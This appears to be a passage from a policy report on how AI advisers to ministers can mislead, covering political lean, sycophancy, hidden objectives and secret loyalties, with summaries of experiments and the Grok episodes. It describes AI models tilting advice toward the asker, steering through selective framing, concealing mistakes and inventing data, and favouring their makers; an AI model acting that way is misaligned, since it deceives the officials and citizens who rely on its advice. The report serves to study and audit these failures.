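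Lee and colleagues acknowledge that published findings may themselves be skewed, because economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print. A model that perfectly reflected the journals would inherit any such skew, as would a ministry's own economists. Economists also have their own leanings. In "Who Said or What Said?", an experiment by Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang, they agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream author. AlgorithmWatch's test on nuclear power found that a chatbot's ratings also changed with the name attached to an argument.

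An AI adviser's lean can mislead a minister even when it reflects the evidence. If most health interventions work, guessing that the next one will work is sensible, but the guess will be wrong for the programmes that fail, which are the ones a minister most needs to hear about. The minister can guard against this by asking which studies of the particular policy the answer relies on.

### The values behind a recommendation

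An adviser can predict every effect of a policy correctly and still show political bias in what it recommends. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied this by telling OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini what effects a proposal would have and asking it only to judge the proposal. The model played a minister or central bank governor and gave a rating from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

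The five kinds of proposal were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast could take one of two values, which gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations per proposal and 640 scenarios in all. Chupilkin ran every scenario 100 times, for a total of 64,000 ratings, and estimated how much each outcome changed the rating on average.

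| Forecast | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin concludes that the model is left of centre, but this conclusion depends heavily on the values chosen for the forecasts. Growth was 2 percentage points above the baseline forecast in the "higher growth" version and 0.5 points above it in the other, so it improved in both. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 100, rose by 2 points in the "higher inequality" version and fell by 2 points in the other. The index usually moves slowly, so this is a big difference, and a conservative minister might also care about it more than about the extra growth. Disliking unemployment is also not confined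 to the left, and the experiment had no human ministers or economists for comparison.

The results are still useful because they show the model's priorities. In this experiment, a proposal that brought both the higher growth and the higher inequality would lose about 11 points overall. When the model played a central bank governor, it gave inflation more weight (12.9 points), but less than unemployment (17.5) or bank stress (18.1). A central bank required by law to put stable prices first would be taking advice from a system with different priorities.

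When four other models rated the fiscal stimulus, unemployment affected every model's ratings the most, by 12 to 42 points depending on the model. Growth changed them by no more than about 6 points. All five models have since been replaced by their makers, and this report did not repeat the experiment on newer ones, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a ministry's chatbot would recommend today.

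The way an official phrases a request can also determine how much a model's values matter. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a "delegate", the model predicted how the person would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how well off each outcome would leave the person in the short and long term, then voted for the better one. The researchers also asked each model for its default view.

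On contested policies such as the minimum wage and immigration, the models' votes moved towards their default views when they acted as trustees with a long-term outlook rather than as delegates. The share of GPT-4o's votes that matched its default view rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was greatest for votes cast on behalf of fictional Republicans, which matched the default 19% of the time when the model was a delegate and 62% when it was a trustee. For Democrats, the share fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

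On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, the trustee approach usually moved votes towards the experts' position. Among Republicans, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. The trustee is therefore less biased than the delegate when measured against expert consensus, but more biased when measured against public opinion. The trustee did not always move votes towards the experts, however. GPT-4o mini opposed higher tariffs, as economists do, for 64% of people as a delegate but for only 3% as a trustee.

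The people were invented, also by an AI model, so the study can't show what would have served anyone's interests. But the difference between the two requests applies to ministers as well. An official who asks what poor households think of a food tax cut is asking for a prediction, which surveys can check, but if the official asks what would be best for those households in the long run, the model's values can influence the answer more.

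### Where a lean comes from

The text a model learns from is one source of bias. Lee and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's models before and after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, both were more accurate on findings that favoured intervention, by 11.5 and 9.9 points, so the gap must have begun with the training text.

Fine-tuning widened these gaps to 16.4 and 20.3 points. This may be because people who grade answers prefer those they agree with, although the comparison can't separate this from other effects of fine-tuning. The newer Claude models don't have a similar gap, which suggests that fine-tuning may also be able to narrow one, but Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail to check.

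A company's instructions can change a model's answers much faster than training can. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. A company could deliberately add an instruction to stress the costs of regulation, which would be much harder to notice than Grok's off-topic remarks.

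A model that searches the web can also pick up a political lean from the sources it finds. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied this during Japan's election in February 2026. They sent five models 36,300 requests from invented voters, each asking which of eleven parties to support. When voters stated no policy view, the models did not uniformly lean left, and three recommended the governing Liberal Democrats more than 40% of the time.

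However, the models mostly recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters. Saying they opposed amending the constitution raised the chance of this recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, even though two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, also opposed an amendment. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources available to the models. Japan's big newspapers block AI companies' software from reading their websites, while the Communist Party runs an open site with its own newspaper, which models sometimes classified as independent news.

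This explanation is only partly convincing. One version of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet a voter's opposition to an amendment raised its recommendations for the Communists by 97 points. The pattern often persisted even without web search. When the researchers tested more powerful models in March, a left-leaning view raised GPT-5.4's recommendations for the Communists by 56 points with search and 60 without. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 43 and 42. But two of the smaller models showed a much weaker effect without search, so sources probably matter more for some models.

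The format of the question may explain some of the rest. If three parties fit a voter equally well, a model that slightly favors one will name it almost every time it has to choose just one. Refusing to choose isn't necessarily neutral either. GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 21% of voters with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning ones.

Government offices face a similar problem with sources, because campaign groups and lobbyists publish their reports for free while many academic journals charge for access. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, Stanford University APARC's summary of the Japanese research, recommends that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a comparable, machine-readable form. A ministry could similarly give its AI adviser a balanced collection of studies to search.

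Some answers that look politically slanted may result from gaps in a model's knowledge. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and had them write the likely official justification for each. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the real justification. The three best models averaged about 4.6. Across all six, proposals that carried out European Union directives or changed procedures averaged 4.5, while one that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.9. For unusual proposals like that one, the models tended to make up plausible reasons from general patterns.

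Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of local context is a bigger danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their experiment didn't measure ideological lean, so it doesn't support this comparison. It also scored models on how well they reproduced the arguments of a bill's sponsors, which can be one-sided, and the scoring model tended to favour longer answers. But the finding about unusual proposals is plausible, and it matters for small countries, where arguments borrowed from elsewhere may favour one side of the local debate.

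### The American rules on neutral AI

The US government has tried to write neutrality into its contracts. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for these or can easily see them.

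In December 2025, the president's budget director issued guidance on how agencies should apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to put both principles into every new language model contract, and into existing contracts where practicable. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for more, such as system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them.

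These rules are still in force in December 2026. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, according to the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Department of Energy (2026) made the principles mandatory in its purchasing in May. In October, the Pentagon issued standard contract language that gives vendors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

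The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has moved the other way. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* describes draft terms from March that required vendors to ensure that their systems gave objective answers and did not intentionally encode partisan judgements. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were still objecting to parts of a revised draft in August, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final clause took effect on 19 October. It drops most of the wording on unbiased AI but lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*.

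Even that narrower phrase is hard to apply. Suppose an official asks what a food tax cut would cost, and the answer includes a paragraph explaining that most of the money would go to richer households. Readers might disagree about whether that paragraph is unsolicited ideology or the most useful part of the answer.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomes the guidance's aim but doubts that agencies can enforce it. Hickok argues that language models only reflect patterns in their training data and have no way to determine what is true. This goes too far, since models can often identify the direction of an economic effect correctly, and agencies can test whether they do. Hickok's objections about enforcement are stronger. Vendors evaluate their own models, and the words "to the extent practicable"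 leave many existing contracts exempt. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained that Grok violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

Agencies could define neutrality more precisely by choosing one standard for each kind of question. For example, they could require equal accuracy on findings that favour either side, or similar answers to matched questions about two parties' proposals, a possible test mentioned in the guidance. But a model can pass one such test and fail another, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash show, so the choice of test partly determines which models count as neutral. The ban on intentional bias also does little about unintended bias from the training text.

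The administration that buys the models currently chooses the standard, and the order's title names only one side's ideology as the problem. A later government could keep the same two principles and judge the same answers the opposite way. Publishing the test questions and results would at least let the opposition see which standard the government had used.

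## Advice that bends to the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the asker seems to believe or want. Unlike a fixed political lean, which pushes every answer the same way, sycophancy pushes each answer toward the asker's side. Suppose three officials ask an AI adviser to rate the case for stricter AI regulation from 0 to 100, and the evidence supports a rating of 50.

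| Adviser | Left-wing minister's office | No office named | Right-wing minister's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lean | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sycophantic | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The sycophantic adviser's ratings average 50, and it gives exactly 50 when it knows nothing about the asker. A test for political bias could therefore detect no problem, even though both ministers' offices get misleading answers.

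### How answers change with the asker's politics

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70–77% of the time when the prompt did not describe the asker. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" and rose to 85–93% when it described the asker as a progressive Democrat.

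Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the models' apparent left-wing lean is sycophancy towards an imagined left-leaning researcher. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, without describing the asker, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. This is some evidence of sycophancy, but a model with a fixed lean might also predict that other people want the answer it gives. The wording of the prompts may also exaggerate how much answers shift when the asker identifies as conservative, because a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer the way a conservative would.

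A user's party label and stated opinion can affect a model's answers differently. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on policy news for users with a described political identity, a stated opinion, both or neither. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). With labels alone, Kimi K2.5's comments for the most right-wing and most left-wing users differed by about 16 points, but when users only stated an opinion, its comments moved away from that opinion. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinions, with a gap of 10.3 points, compared with 4.6 for labels. An office that tested a model with only one kind of cue could badly misjudge how much its answers depend on the user's politics.

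The effect of labels is also harder to notice. The AI judges found that comments left out one side's facts 9% of the time with no cue, 20% with a label and 28% with an opinion. Users who haven't expressed an opinion have less reason to suspect that the reply is agreeing with them. But the prompts told the models to write for a user with the given background, which encourages tailoring, and the AI judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

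Departments can easily supply such labels by accident, for example by naming the minister and party in a tool's system prompt, which officials usually can't see. Removing the labels may not be enough. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used simulated users who had political personas but never stated an ideology. The chatbots still moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

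### What AlgorithmWatch's tests can show

AlgorithmWatch tested a model with two invented emails about AI regulation. The model backed strong rules for Saskia Esken's centre-left office and caution for Friedrich Merz's centre-right one. Each email named the politician and described the office's worries, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the opinion.

The prompt also encouraged tailoring. According to AlgorithmWatch, the prompt described both offices as wanting help to sharpen their testimony and instructed the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". A human aide with those instructions might well write two one-sided briefs, but the prompt also called for an evidence-based assessment of which position had better support, and the evidence was the same for both offices. The model wrote both contradictory assessments in response to a single prompt. Anyone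 who read both would notice the contradiction, but each office would see only its own assessment.

The tests were small, and swapping names did not always cause a reversal. In some replies, the chatbot acknowledged that it was being asked to support a particular view.

AlgorithmWatch found a related problem in a test on nuclear power, where the same argument scored 0.78 or 0.58 depending on the institution named as its source. This isn't strictly sycophancy, because the name was the source's, not the asker's. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the 26 test runs behind this work, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The ratings did not change in eight of the runs. Most runs presented all the sources one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

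Loi then ran a larger study that collected 2,976 ratings in separate requests and included newer models. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument about the same for both groups (0.74 and 0.72). A general preference for College Republicans would have raised their rating on both arguments, so it can't explain this difference. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

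Loi argues that a model should sometimes take the source into account. If nobody can check a claim, it matters whether the person making it had something to lose by making it. But when an argument's reasoning is fully stated, its strength shouldn't depend on who wrote it. An official can avoid mixing the two judgments by asking separately whether the source is credible and whether the argument is strong.

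### Why training on approval can produce agreement

To fine-tune a model on people's preferences, developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer answers that accept the premise of their question, the reward model can learn to favour agreement, and adjusting the main model can then amplify this tendency.

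Suppose an official's question contains a mistake. Before this training, the model accepts the mistake with probability $a$. People who compare an answer that accepts it with one that corrects it choose the first with probability $p$. In a standard mathematical description of the training, the new probability $a'$ satisfies

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the developer optimises for the reward. If the model accepts the mistake 30% of the time at first, and people prefer agreement in just 55% of comparisons, the model will accept it 54% of the time when $k$ is 5, 76% when $k$ is 10 and 96% when $k$ is 20. A slight preference has become a strong habit.

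The same process would reduce sycophancy if people slightly preferred the correction. With $p$ at 45% and $k$ at 10, the model would accept the mistake only 5% of the time. So a lot depends on whether the people comparing answers can recognise the right one. Most can if the question is about a capital city, but few know how much of a food tax cut shops would pass on to customers. On questions like that, they may have to judge mostly by whether the answer sounds reasonable.

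Training a model to get its facts right doesn't necessarily solve this, according to a report by Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news agency. The replies to Esken's and Merz's offices could each have contained only true statements and still reached opposite conclusions.

### What a sycophantic adviser costs a careful user

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show mathematically why a minister who knows that an adviser is sycophantic can only partly correct for it. In their model, the adviser knows more than the user about a fact that matters to the user. It aims both to be accurate and to make users feel well off, so it tilts its advice towards what each user would like to believe. These aims can stand for whatever training has rewarded. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposed treating an AI system as if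 it had preferences of its own, which is a fairly new approach in economics.

In a simplified example, a minister wants to cut the sales tax on food, and there is a 50% chance that shops would pass on most of the cut. An honest adviser always reports correctly whether they would. A sycophantic adviser says they would whenever that is true, and also 40% of the time when it is false.

The minister then hears good news 50 + 20 = 70% of the time, and it is true in 50 of those 70 cases. A minister who understands the adviser will therefore correctly treat good news as 71% likely to be true. This removes the predictable tilt, but the minister still can't tell which good news is false. A minister who acts on the adviser's reports is right 80% of the time, compared with 100% with an honest adviser. Careful reading can't recover the missing information, because it was lost before the advice reached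 the minister.

A minister who doesn't realise that the adviser tilts its answers takes good news as certain. The adviser would tilt the other way for an opponent of the tax cut, with false reports that shops would keep the money. If both ministers trust it completely, 40% of the time they will be certain of opposite answers to the same question. Egorov and Sonin find that users who underestimate the tilt can become polarised in this way.

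The harm also depends on what the minister had good reason to expect before asking. In the next table, the adviser's habits stay the same and only the chance that shops would pass on the cut changes.

| Chance that shops pass on the cut | Minister is right without advice | Minister is right with sycophantic advice | Loss compared with honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 4 points |
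| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20 points |
| 30% | 70% | 72% | 28 points |

The minister in the first row wants the tax cut and rightly expects it to work, so the adviser rarely has bad news to hide. The minister in the last row also wants it but has good reason to doubt it will work, and gets almost nothing from the advice. In Egorov and Sonin's full model, where the adviser also adjusts its tilt to the user, the distortion likewise matters most when people's political preferences and beliefs point in different directions. By contrast, the usual worry about echo chambers is about people whose beliefs already match their politics.

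In the model, better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice. So a ministry that loses its own experts could get worse advice, as well as being less able to check it. When users know about the tilt, the adviser's messages can also become less informative. A plausible reason is that users discount the advice and the adviser exaggerates more in response, just as referees praise job candidates more because employers discount their praise.

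These results are about an idealised adviser, and experiments are needed to find out how closely real chatbots resemble it. Egorov and Sonin propose varying what users say they want separately from what they say they believe. Even where researchers can't change the facts, they could then work out how strongly an AI system's answers depend on them.

### An experiment in which sycophantic advice helped

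*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. About 1,500 American adults each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

People first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. They measured, in standard deviations, the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

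| Condition | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, but it still reduced the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82% had predicted that it would widen the gap. People also made smaller errors with it on questions that had a right answer, so they weren't just moving towards the middle. The chatbot probably helped because 38% of its points went against the user's leaning, including some the user hadn't considered.

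Extra sycophancy removed most of this effect. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost as wide as with no chatbot, and the small difference could be due to chance. The more sycophantic chatbot also seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, yet it made people more certain of their answers. A minister who feels surer after consulting an AI adviser should therefore not take that feeling as a sign of good advice.

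These results are compatible with Egorov and Sonin's theory, which implies that a sycophantic adviser is worse than an honest one but can be better than none. In the example with a 50% chance, sycophantic advice raised the minister's accuracy from 50% to 80%. The experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, but it is evidence against the fear that people generally take flattering advice at face value and become more extreme.

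Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models. All of them gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so companies have little reason to make their models more flattering.

### Whether a minister's office would benefit in the same way

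The participants had held their views for a few minutes and had made no promises to anyone. A minister may ask about a policy that was in the party's manifesto, and would suffer politically for changing course. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake. They cite a study by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not affect attitudes to four divisive political issues, but explicitly sycophantic models sometimes did.

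Ministers also often get AI advice through their staff. Suppose a chatbot gives an official 62 points in favour of a policy the minister likes and 38 against. The official, who also knows this, keeps nine in ten of the favourable points and half of the others. The briefing then has about 56 points in favour and 19 against, so 75% of its points support the minister's view. That is close to the 77% at which the benefit in the experiment almost vanished, even though the official used an ordinary chatbot.

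The minister's office has some advantages over people in an online experiment. Its staff usually know more about the subject and can spend longer than four minutes on a question. Other ministries may oppose the policy and will point out what the briefing omits.

Human advisers flatter ministers too. In "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that employees whose manager judges their work subjectively have an incentive to report what the manager already believes. Training a model on people's approval creates much the same incentive. Many countries protect civil servants from dismissal partly so that they can give unwelcome advice, and an AI adviser has no equivalent protection. But an official can ask a chatbot for the strongest case against the minister's policy without putting anyone's career at risk.

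### Missing caution about cause and effect

An adviser can also please the asker by leaving out a doubt that would make a recommendation harder to use. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested for this in OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each of six scenarios described a correlation that did not establish cause and effect. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry.

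One version of the prompt asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice on a management decision. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the correlation. Of the replies to the academic prompt, 92–100% were cautious, depending on the model, compared with only 7–18% of replies to the practical one.

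Most of the cautious replies to practical prompts came from a single scenario, about how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The other five scenarios took a course of action for granted, such as how to present a proposal effectively, and only 1 of 200 replies to them was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, so it needs further testing. If it holds, an official who asks how to present the evidence for a food tax cut is much less likely to hear about weaknesses in that evidence than one who asks how to judge it.

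The models could identify the problems when prompted. After each practical reply, Okumura asked the model to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, without mentioning any particular flaw. The share of cautious replies then rose to 73% for Gemini and 93–100% for the others.

The academic prompt and the follow-up both mentioned causal relationships and the practical prompt did not, so the study doesn't cleanly compare academic and practical settings. The safer conclusion is that these models rarely raised the issue unless someone asked. The study also used only Japanese prompts about companies adopting AI, and one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored all the replies.

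Okumura proposes having one model write a recommendation and a separate model check its causal claims. The second model's prompt would not include the request for a persuasive proposal, so that model might be less likely to overlook weak evidence. Okumura hasn't tested this arrangement. All six scenarios had weak evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a checking model would also flag claims backed by a well-run trial. If it flagged everything, officials would soon learn to ignore it.

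## Hidden objectives and undisclosed loyalties

An AI adviser can also slant its advice towards an outcome unrelated to what the asker wants. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's answers but has not been disclosed to its users. "Aim" here means only that the answers change in whatever way would help bring about a particular outcome, not that the model wants things as a person does.

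A test for political bias can easily miss a hidden objective. Suppose an AI adviser's hidden objective is to raise supermarket profits. It might support a government subsidy for food shops and oppose a cap on food prices. A test that averaged these answers would show no lean, because the first looks interventionist and the second looks pro-market, even though both would help raise supermarket profits.

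### Where hidden objectives come from

Some hidden objectives arise by accident in training. For example, if graders reward answers that look complete, a model may learn to make its work look complete even when it isn't. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*. An official who asked such a model for twenty years of food prices might get a full table with some invented numbers.

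A bias that looks like a deliberately planted loyalty can be accidental. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o and Google's Gemini rated job candidates and software linked to one model or the other. The researchers told each model that it was either ChatGPT or Gemini, and in 20 of 24 tests the models gave higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. Because changing one line of the prompt changed which option the models favored, neither company is likely to have planted the preference.

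Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models also favour AI in general. When only the job title was changed to an AI-related one, models predicted a salary about 10% higher. A minister deciding how to spend a training budget could therefore get advice biased towards AI courses. The models may simply have picked up this bias from enthusiastic writing about AI, and nobody has shown that a company planned it.

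Developers can also plant a hidden objective on purpose, and so can intruders who tamper with a model without the developer's knowledge. The aim might be to sell subscriptions or to weaken support for AI regulation. A planted objective that serves a particular person, company or state is a secret loyalty.

According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026), a secret loyalty may operate only in narrow circumstances or in every conversation, and the model may take one fixed action or choose whatever would most help the party it serves. An adviser that played down the case for sanctions on one country but was otherwise impartial would have a narrow loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* ranks leaders of AI projects as the most dangerous source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

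Users can't tell from an answer whether the objective that shaped it was accidental or planted by the developer. Once someone finds the objective, a developer will usually want to remove it if it was accidental, but a developer that planted it has good reason to claim it was an accident.

### Steering a decision without a false statement

Suppose five studies of earlier food tax cuts found that shops passed on 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the savings to customers. A minister is considering a £400 million cut, and the briefing has room for two of these studies.

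| Studies the adviser cites | Average share passed on | Shoppers' saving |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60% | £240 million |
| The two highest | 82.5% | £330 million |
| The two lowest | 37.5% | £150 million |

Suppose a rival cash scheme would get £300 million to households. The tax cut looks better than the scheme if judged by the two studies with the highest estimates, but worse if judged by all five. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because both studies exist and the figures are correct.

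An adviser can steer a reader without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Twenty of the scenarios were about public policy. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular result, such as higher enrolment. The instructions did not ask for deception.

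When the models had an institution's goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But they moved favourable facts forward, so the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points. They also changed the wording, such as by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". On a scale from −1 to 1, the average wording moved 0.2 towards the institution's goal, equivalent to one neutral description in five becoming favourable. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones.

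*JANUS* measured texts, so it does not show how much such changes would influence a decision. Other experiments suggest that steering can work well. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could mislead people even when the researchers restricted it to true claims.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people rate options in invented personal and financial decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option. In financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to one of these advisers, and roughly a third of the time after talking to a neutral one. Advisers that also had a list of psychological tactics were no more effective at this than those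 with only the objective.

Between 79% and 87% of people in the financial scenarios still called the steering advisers helpful, though 13% to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The advisers could make false claims, and some of the products they promoted didn't exist, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of truthful steering. The participants also decided alone, without the staff a minister has.

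### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how he bought an account to check. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. Grok displays a summary of its working, which showed a search for Musk's stance and another for Musk's own posts on the social network X. The answer was "Israel".

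The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user reported a run in which Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

Willison doubted that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk. The system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, did not mention Musk and called for sources representing all parties to a controversy. His best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and used the owner's opinions when asked for its own. The computer scientist Talia Ringer offered a similar explanation in an Associated Press report published by the Daily Herald, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. According to the report, xAI had not published the technical description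 that usually accompanies a new model, and did not reply to questions.

On 15 July, xAI gave much the same account, saying that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Willison recorded that xAI then added an instruction to the prompt that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This quick correction did not change whatever the model had learned in training that led to the searches.

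An AI adviser's objective can be visible to the person who asks the question but hidden from the person who makes the decision. By xAI's own description, Grok was trying to match the company's views, and xAI had not told users this. Anyone who opened the model's working could see its searches, which is how users found them. In a government office, the official who typed the question could have seen them too, but a minister who received a one-page briefing without the working could not.

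If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended Grok's searches, so they were not a secret loyalty. Outsiders can't inspect the training, but the other user's run supports xAI's explanation, since a model loyal to Musk would be unlikely to look up its own past statements instead of his. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* overstates the case by saying that an unnamed model, evidently Grok, "systematically" consulted one person's views, because a small change of wording was enough to get a different kind of answer.

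An earlier episode fits the definition of a secret loyalty better. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change. Someone had written the instruction on purpose, it protected two named people, and xAI had not announced it, though it was crude enough for users to find just by asking.

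### Models that go easy on their makers

Finke and Casper also looked for a subtler loyalty in commercially available models. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' models and asked for comments in 25 ways. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated its own controversies than those of the other companies.

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all favoured their makers by more than chance could plausibly explain. There was no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15. In one of the most extreme examples, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about the searches for Musk's opinions and was asked how the user should treat xAI in future. It recommended no changes and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk".

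The experiment can't show why this happens. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the models might have absorbed its press releases along with everything else about it. The effect matters most when a ministry asks an AI adviser about AI, for example whether to renew the supplier's contract or how strictly to regulate it. As with political bias, a single answer wouldn't reveal the effect, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect it.

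### How often an audit finds what is there

Researchers can measure how well audits work by testing them on models known to have a hidden behaviour. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and rarely discloses it when asked.

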